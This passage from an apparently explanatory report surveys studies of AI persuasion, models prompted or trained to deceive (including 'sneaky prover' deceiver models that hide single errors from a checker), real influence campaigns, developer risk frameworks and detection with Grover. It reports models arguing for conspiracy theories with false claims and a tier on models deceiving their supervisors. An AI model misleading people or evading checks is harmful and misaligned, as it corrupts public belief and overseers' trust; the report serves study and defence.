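| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude's honest arguments raised that by 12.2 points, and its misleading ones lowered it by 15.1. But people working alone had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so the honest arguments removed about two-fifths of the errors, while the misleading ones removed about a fifth of the correct answers. Honest arguments therefore seem to have a real advantage, at least on questions where people have some idea of the answer.

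Participants also became warier of Claude's wrong answers. The rate at which they followed it to one fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while how often they followed it to a right answer didn't clearly change. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less afterwards, 60.5 percent of the time compared with 72.6 percent. Someone who reads a single post from a stranger has no earlier answers to judge that stranger by.

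In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points with honest persuasion and fell by 17.5 with deceptive persuasion. Claude and DeepSeek both wrote several times as much as the human persuaders. They also used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and this partly accounted for Claude's advantage over people.

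### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since people often hold on to them despite contrary evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against it. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too.

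The study has since needed correcting, but its finding seems to have survived. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20 percent that remains after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

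*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) later tested debunking conversations on theories about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump, soon after it happened. A conversation with a model reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. Two months later, after a second attempt, the people who had talked to the model were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation and found that most of the changes made little difference. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which it also didn't matter whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

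### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested the opposite in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Participants began with an average belief of about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, which left similar room to move either way. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

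| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

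GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it when it wasn't instructed to be accurate. In the first experiment, people rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against. One participant in the second experiment went from 49 to 99 in their belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. But very large changes were more common away from the theory than towards it. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it.

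A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points even when the researchers told the model to argue for them. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but a propagandist would use a different model.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory it was told to promote. It could still mislead people with mostly accurate statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call paltering. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by about 11 points. A checker that judges each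 statement separately would approve most of such a conversation.

After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. But participants received the correction immediately, along with an admission that they had been deceived. People who read disinformation online may never see a correction, or may see it weeks later from a source they distrust.

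Persuading people of a theory also did not clearly make them more willing to spread it. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After they heard arguments against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After they heard arguments for it from Claude or Grok, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. This matters because disinformation spreads further when ordinary people pass it on, although what people say they would share may differ from what they actually share.

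These experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found that an unrelated chat hardly changed belief. The researchers also measured belief straight after the conversation. The two-month result from 2024 concerns people whom a model had talked out of a conspiracy theory, and newly acquired false beliefs may not last as long.

### Do persuasive models lie more?

Researchers can rarely mark a political opinion right or wrong, but they can check the facts that a model offers to support it. In the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, after testing the AI's ratings against those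 of professional fact-checkers.

Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

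Participants in these conversations had no easy way to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. In the newer of the two versions of GPT-4o compared, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when the model had to concentrate on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

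The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Models that made more claims were more persuasive, but once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones had no detectable additional effect. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments also suggest that false claims weren't the cause, since Claude used them about half as often as Gemini and moved people further towards the theories, although the two models differ in many other ways. The simplest explanation is that a model told to give a lot of evidence starts to run out of good evidence, and people don't notice the drop in quality.

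Another result supports the idea that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average and outperformed elite debaters, even after coaching. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to as much text as a person could produce.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Short conversations with AI models shifted support for candidates by more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Again the models relied mainly on facts. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing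 candidates, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

### Would people pay this much attention?

Nearly all these participants were paid volunteers who gave the AI their full attention. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although people could have stopped after two turns for the same pay. They were apparently interested, but they had still signed up for a study and had nothing else competing for their time. Hackenburg and colleagues think attention may be the main limit on AI persuasion in practice, because few people will choose to have long political discussions full of facts.

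Most disinformation takes the form of posts, articles and videos, which people can skim or ignore. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. Reading a message still shifted opinions by about seven points, which is a considerable effect for such a short text, but these participants had agreed to read it.

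The experiments also kept friends and rival campaigns out of the conversation, and Liu and colleagues banned their participants from searching the web. Outside the laboratory, people can look a claim up, although they may find more falsehoods when they do. On the other hand, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which is more warning than real readers would have. An AI that hid its intent might therefore be more persuasive, though the artificial setting probably exaggerates the effects in other ways.

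People may also trust chatbots more than they trust political posts. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study in which people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying its answers made them more sceptical.

### Prompted to mislead or trained to

None of these experiments used a model trained to deceive, as the sneaky prover was. Danry and colleagues had an ordinary GPT-3 complete a sentence, and the researchers in the quiz and conspiracy experiments told models what to argue. In the first conspiracy experiment, additional training had removed GPT-4o's safeguards, but the model had not been trained to deceive. This version was not significantly more persuasive than the standard one.

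Hackenburg and colleagues did train for persuasion, using earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, the average gain was only about 0.6 points. The method rewarded persuasion whether or not the reply was true, while a sneaky prover has to make its checker accept something false. The result is therefore evidence that training can make a model more persuasive, but not that practice at deception makes falsehoods more believable.

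The only evidence from human readers on the sneaky prover itself is the flawed pilot on school mathematics. Still, there is some reason to think that its later style, with one small error in otherwise sound reasoning, would mislead people on other subjects. In the headline experiment, deceptive explanations of false headlines were more convincing when the conclusion followed from the premises. Training a model to keep its reasoning valid and hide the error in a single premise might produce more explanations of that kind. But Danry and colleagues compared explanations that GPT-3 happened to write without such training, and a wrong division in a sum about paint is very different from a false claim about vaccines.

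A direct test would show some people bare false claims on public matters, others arguments for those claims from a prompted model, and others arguments from the same model after deception training. The researchers would have to correct every participant afterwards, which would make it hard to measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

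## What would such a model add to what propagandists already have?

For a deceiver model to damage public debate, a developer would have to build one, and a propagandist would have to obtain it or repeat the training. The model's skill would have to extend from problems with an answer key to matters the public argues about, and its output would have to reach people who believed it.

Much of the harm done with such a model might have happened anyway, because propagandists already have capable models. Marginal uplift is what a tool adds to what a malicious user could already do. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, defines it similarly for its investigations as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it.

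The risk a deceiver model adds should be measured against a propagandist who already uses an ordinary model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise judging any increase in risk against an appropriate base case. A comparison with a propagandist who has no AI would overstate the deceiver model's effect, because an ordinary model would account for most of the difference.

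Suppose an ordinary model writes a false article that reaches 2,000 people and convinces 4 percent of them, or 80 people. If a deceiver model's version convinced 5 percent, it would win over 20 more people, while doubling the ordinary article's readership would win over 80 more. On a television channel with two million viewers, the same one-point improvement would win over 20,000 more. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why better arguments are most useful to someone who already has a large audience.

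### Getting hold of one

The deceiver models that researchers have built so far mostly write faulty mathematics. A propagandist wouldn't need to steal one, since Kim and Lee trained theirs from small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and much stronger ones are available. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Training a large model still takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, but a government agency could afford both.

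Someone who runs a model on their own computers can also retrain it without any AI company noticing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. But the two Chinese campaigns in the report used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not tell why.

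But easy access to good models also makes the specialised one less valuable. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) is about ordinary models, and its title states its main finding. A propagandist who can get such content just by asking has less reason to spend months on adversarial training.

### From answer keys to public disputes

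The weakest part of the argument is the step from mathematics to public controversy. None of the research on prover-verifier games tested whether a model that has learned to write convincing wrong solutions to math problems becomes better at misleading people about vaccines or immigration.

A propagandist could try training a model directly on public matters, using fact-checkers' rulings on individual claims and the many settled questions in medicine as ground truth. But many political disputes have no verified answers, and when training on those, the propagandist would have no way to distinguish a successful lie from a good argument.

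It's also unclear why a propagandist would want that distinction, since they want people to reach a particular conclusion and don't care whether the argument for it is sound. They could drop the answer key and reward the model for changing minds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models this way, and the method already works on political subjects.

The game trains a model to get past a checker as well as to persuade. A model trained only to persuade may make claims that a fact-checker can quickly refute, while a sneaky prover gets little reward when the verifier catches its error. The distinctive benefit of a deceiver model to propagandists would therefore be falsehoods that survive checking, which matters only where somebody checks their claims.

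### What campaigns use AI for

The clearest measurement of what ordinary AI added to a real campaign comes from DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), a team led by Morgan Wack of Clemson University compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI tools. The site published more articles on a wider range of topics after the change, and in a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that output doubled and that the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles. Because the study followed a single site over time, other changes in how the site operated may explain part of the growth.

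Propagandists used to need a large staff for this kind of volume. During the 2016 American election, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Anthropic traced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on roughly 70 fake news sites, to one account belonging to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. But the Russian agency's material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, while most of LKM's articles drew little visible response. Researchers still debate whether even the Russian effort had any effect.

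AI developers often rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. It runs from Category One, for activity confined to one platform, to Category Six, for campaigns that prompt a policy response or call for violence. The ratings below come from the two reports already mentioned and from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

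| Campaign | Main use of AI | Reach | Category | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese accounts criticising US tariffs and technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One | OpenAI |
| LKM Company's fake news sites | Writing and rewriting articles | Little engagement | Two | Anthropic |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | Running about 1,000 fake accounts, profiling voters, rewriting news | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two | Anthropic |
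| International Burke Institute, a Russian-promoted "think tank" | Social media posts | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most of its Telegram channels | Low Three | OpenAI |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff management | Daily FM broadcasts, carried by local news outlets | Four | Anthropic |

The campaign with the highest rating had a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017, long before the campaign used AI. Across its cases, Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement and that the widest reach came through state media. People producing material for the Russian outlets Sputnik and RT used Claude as a kind of sub-editor, which let one employee do the work of several. The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram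 post with about 2,000 views to copy read on air.

Writing text also doesn't seem to be the part of a campaign that takes the most resources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. In one case from the same investigations, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on a much wider effort, which OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

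Many campaigns also work by repetition. People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes how propagandists exploit this by posting one handwritten message repeatedly from different accounts. A careful argument adds little to this method. Ordinary models can already vary the wording. They can also supply fake personas and supportive comments, both covered in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*.

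These findings all point to a small uplift for mass campaigns, but the threat reports probably miss some of the most capable operators. A company can see only what happens on its own service, so its reports would not include a campaign run entirely on local models. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable or new, and it shut down some campaigns before they could build an audience, so they might otherwise have reached more people. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) found that political elites in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey use AI for propaganda to different degrees and in different ways. They criticise other scholars for assuming that AI's effect must be transformative.

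### What people expected in 2023

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI published a forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected cheap machine-written text to bring in more propagandists and make firms that sell influence more important. They also expected larger campaigns, which might use chatbots to talk to people individually. The messages might become more persuasive, and would be harder to detect because propagandists would no longer have to reuse the same wording.

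Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* that such models could make disinformation harder to detect. Fact-checkers concentrate on claims that spread widely. If a model rewrites a claim endlessly and each version reaches only a few people, the versions together could reach as many people as a viral post without any of them attracting a fact-checker's attention.

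The forecast was right about the firms. LKM Company's sites took whatever political position the customer paid for, and an Istanbul technology company sold access to the Malaysian platform. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, told Axios that generative AI had cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. The nine influence campaigns in Anthropic's report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026).

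Campaigns did get larger. Personal conversations have been rarer in the published cases, though in one case Anthropic published, someone cloned a real activist's account to talk live with the activist's contacts in Iran.

There is much less evidence that real propaganda became more persuasive. The articles on DCWeekly stayed about as persuasive as before, even though laboratory experiments show that conversations with AI can change minds.

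The prediction about detection has had mixed results. LKM's sites were exposed when they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. The company that runs a commercial model can also see how people use it, which is how OpenAI found the Burke Institute campaign. OpenAI investigated some AI-generated posts, which led it to a much larger operation whose website contained no text from OpenAI's models. A propagandist using a private deceiver model would avoid the company's scrutiny, but so would one using any other open-weight model.

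### Readers who check

The strongest argument that such a model would help propagandists a lot is that it could mislead the small audience of journalists, policy analysts, doctors and officials' advisers who check at least some of what they read. A crude falsehood is unlikely to get far with them, but they might accept an article with real sources, correct figures and one faulty inference. The sneaky prover's later solutions had this form. If a newspaper then repeated the conclusion, a campaign with few readers of its own would gain the newspaper's audience and some of its credibility.

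Propagandists seem to want expert approval. The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community", named Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favourably. But OpenAI found that 34 of 36 articles linked to those experts were copied from work published elsewhere. The site attributed one of them, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had not recognised the Russian word for "traffic light".

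This site lacked original research that favoured Russia and stood up to a quick check. A deceiver model could in principle have supplied it, but so could a good ordinary model, at least for an article in the style of a think tank. The people promoting the institute had ChatGPT and used it mainly to write social media posts, which suggests they lacked effort or interest more than skill. A better-run operation might make different choices.

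Other propagandists have taken more trouble. Anthropic uncovered ghost-written testimony that someone delivered to the UN Human Rights Council, and dossiers intended to counter the work of UN special rapporteurs, who are independent human rights experts. Both audiences included people who examine evidence professionally. The users had only ordinary models, whose caution sometimes got in their way. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

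None of this measures how often experts would miss an error hidden by a deceiver model. That would depend on how much time they had and whether the error was in their own field. A doctor might spot a false step in an argument about vaccines but miss one in an argument about tariffs. Such a model may therefore add little to campaigns that rely on volume, but much more to a patient operator trying to deceive a few influential readers. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. The second is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

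### How developers classify the risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its first set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from that list. The company now gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (close to a test of marginal uplift), and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion had failed, but propaganda is very old and usually works slowly, so it would be hard for persuasion to qualify as "net new" or as instantaneous or irremediable. The company said it would rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

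Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe criticised the removal, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). Adler's objection may matter more here, because a deceiver model is a fine-tuned model.

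New laws in California and the European Union have since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with them, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and includes influence operations and election interference in the definition. The framework sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring makes sense for campaigns run through ChatGPT, since their harm depends so much on accounts and distribution, but it doesn't cover a model that someone trains and runs privately.

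Anthropic makes a similar division. Its voluntary policy sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Its legal compliance framework, published in December 2025, also covers harmful manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further and sets a threshold, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderately strict security for such models, because the harm would build slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) measures manipulation by randomly assigning people to a condition without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model told to steer them,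 then comparing their attitudes before and after.

The framework uses two baselines. It defines the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, but when the company decides whether to release a model, it may also consider what is already available. The company reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That is fair for a single release, but each release also raises the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could together add a lot of risk even if each adds little. Raman and colleagues make the related criticism that industry frameworks focus on catastrophic misuse and leave out slow damage such as the decline of democratic norms.

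Google DeepMind's threshold covers changes in belief over the course of interactions with a model, so it may not apply to a finished article that misleads experts. OpenAI lists a very similar ability under loss of control, where the second of three tiers describes a model that can complete complex software projects and insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. That tier addresses the risk that the model would deceive the people supervising it. OpenAI has no matching tier for someone who uses the same skill to deceive the public.

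## Does the best generator make the best detector, and should it be released?

In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built a model that writes fake news. They found it was also the best available detector of its own articles and argued that this was a reason to release it. Anyone who builds a deceiver model to train a critic faces much the same choice about whether to release it.

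*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model trained on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. Grover could fill in any part of an article, including the headline, date and authors, from the other parts. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and the name of a newspaper, it would write the article in that newspaper's style. It could then invent a byline and improve the headline. The sneaky prover was rewarded for deception, but Grover was trained only to predict the next word of real news, and the falsehood came from the user.

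The researchers had Grover rewrite articles from propaganda websites, then paid online workers to rate both versions. On a three-point scale of trustworthiness, the originals averaged 2.19 and Grover's versions 2.42. For ordinary news, people preferred the human articles. But the workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends mostly on style, so a higher rating for an article about vaccines and autism does not necessarily mean it would convince more people that vaccines cause autism.

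### How well Grover caught Grover

To make a detector, Zellers and colleagues took a slightly earlier copy of Grover and trained it to label articles as human or machine, using 5,000 of each. They did the same with other models. Grover reached 92 percent accuracy on new articles, compared with 50 percent for guessing. According to their abstract, the best alternative reached 73 percent.

Much of that gap comes from model size. Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. The table shows how accurately some of the detectors separated human-written articles from those written by three versions of Grover.

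| Detector | Detector's size | Against Grover, 1.5 billion | Against Grover, 355 million | Against Grover, 124 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

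GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model with the same architecture as Grover. BERT is a Google model for analysing text rather than writing it, and FastText is a simple classifier based on short runs of words.

The largest Grover detector, with 1.5 billion parameters, was 98.7 percent accurate against the 355-million-parameter generator. A 355-million-parameter Grover detector was only 79.5 percent accurate against the 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The other detectors had at most 355 million parameters. At that size, Grover beat GPT-2 by about nine points against the largest generator, and increasing Grover to 1.5 billion parameters added another 12. Using a detector from the same model family as the generator therefore did help, but a propagandist with a larger model than the defenders had would have got many articles past them.

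The detector also needed examples from the particular generator it was trying to detect. With at most a few hundred articles from the largest Grover, it did little better than guessing. Adding several thousand articles from the 355-million-parameter version raised its accuracy to about 78 percent. Defenders facing a new propaganda site would probably have few examples at first, because platforms collect them by detecting the site.

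### The traces in the text

Grover's detector relied on statistical side effects of the way language models write. During training, a model predicts the next word of text a person wrote. When it writes, it continues from its own words, and small oddities build up, a problem called exposure bias. Grover assigned its own freely written text lower and lower probability, compared with human text, as an article went on.

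Developers reduce this drift by stopping the model from choosing very improbable words. In nucleus sampling, which Zellers and colleagues used, the model picks each word from the most probable candidates that together account for, say, 96 percent of the probability. But people also use improbable words. If Grover's probabilities matched human writing perfectly, people would choose about one word in 25 from the excluded 4 percent. About 98.3 percent of 100-word human passages would then contain at least one such word (1 minus 0.96 to the power of 100), but no passage by Grover would. To use this difference, a detector has to work out where the cut-off lies. Zellers and colleagues suggest that a copy of Grover does this best because its probabilities are close to the generator's.

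Grover would leave the same traces in an accurate football report as in a hoax about vaccines, so detecting them doesn't show whether an article is true. The training labels recorded only who had written each article. They took almost no work to produce because nobody had to check the claims, whereas the prover-verifier game needs an answer key. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence", while people judge an article against what they know about the world.

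### Machine-written does not mean false

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether Grover's detector could learn to separate true text from false. Researchers have long used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to identify authors and, with some success, to spot lies, because people tend to write differently when they are lying. But language models produce true and false sentences in much the same style.

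In one test, Grover wrote answers to questions and added them to CNN articles, and people marked the answers true or false. The retrained detector was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always choosing the more common label. Some of that success came from length, since the false answers tended to be longer. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent.

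In another test, a program reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting "not" and "no". One article reported that Betsy DeVos, the nominee for US education secretary, had suggested that some school officials should be allowed to carry guns to defend against grizzly bears. In the altered version, she suggested that they should not. The detector was right only 53 percent of the time when an article contained two such changes, and 65 percent when it contained ten. But it was 95 percent accurate at recognising human-written articles to which a machine had added one sentence.

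Two volunteers also tried to sort true answers from false ones. The one who had only the text scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed falsehoods and false alarms, while the one who could look things up scored 0.84. The detector scored 0.71. Two people are far too few for a reliable figure, but the result is unsurprising, and it suggests that an automated critic of online claims will need outside sources more than the ability to judge writing style.

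Knowing that a machine wrote something has also become less informative as ordinary writers have taken up AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports an audit of 186,000 articles published in the summer of 2025. The commercial detector Pangram flagged about 9 percent of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims, so machine authorship is some evidence of error. But it does not show which claim is wrong, and a platform that removed every flagged article would presumably remove many accurate ones, such as weather reports.

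Fake news detectors can make the same mistake. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier research in which detectors classified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Some detectors' F1 scores also fell by up to 38 percent when a model rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news items on two separate scales, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. They point out that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. The participants could not tell machine-written text from human text, but about 98 percent of the items were machine-written, so this comparison rests on very few human-written ones.

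### Does the detector have to be the generator?

Zellers and colleagues' case for releasing Grover depended on it being the best detector of its own output. OpenAI soon found that this did not hold for GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector trained from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text the way GPT-2 does. The detector recognised the largest GPT-2's output with about 95 percent accuracy and consistently beat detectors made from GPT-2 models of similar size. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) later reported that small, partly trained models were the best at recognising text from a range of generators. It mattered little whether the detector and the generator had trained on the same data.

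Today the most capable models are again among the best detectors, but for a different reason. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models who had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts, and Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated strongly with general capability (0.94), and open-weight models did worse. The researchers found little sign that models had an advantage in recognising their own writing.

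If another model can detect the text as well as the generator can, defenders need samples of the generator's output but not the generator itself. The samples have to come from a strong enough version of the generator. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on the largest GPT-2's text also worked on text from the smaller versions, but detectors trained on the smaller versions' text did worse against the largest. In May 2019, OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 while withholding the two largest models.

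A model may even be a worse judge of whether its own claims are true. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write news stories containing errors, then had each model check individual claims from both sets.

| Checker | Wrong about claims from GPT-4o's stories | Wrong about claims from GLM-4's stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.4% |
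| GLM-4 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Each model made more mistakes on its own stories. But GLM-4 gave no verdict on 57 percent of the claims from GPT-4o's stories, compared with 45 percent for GPT-4o, so it made fewer mistakes there partly because it answered less often. Search results helped GPT-4o reach a verdict on many more claims from its own stories. Its correct and properly reasoned verdicts rose from 49 to 69 percent, but its wrong verdicts also rose, from 4.7 to 13 percent, often because the search results were irrelevant.

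*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check answers to questions about medical images, which were especially inclined to accept their own wrong answers. A model may simply be bad at judging the questions it is bad at answering, and favour its own answers less than it seems to. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), only 10.4 percent of models' apparent preference for their own answers exceeded a control baseline. Either way, a critic made from the same model as the deceiver could have this problem, because it would lack the same knowledge.

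### The case for releasing Grover

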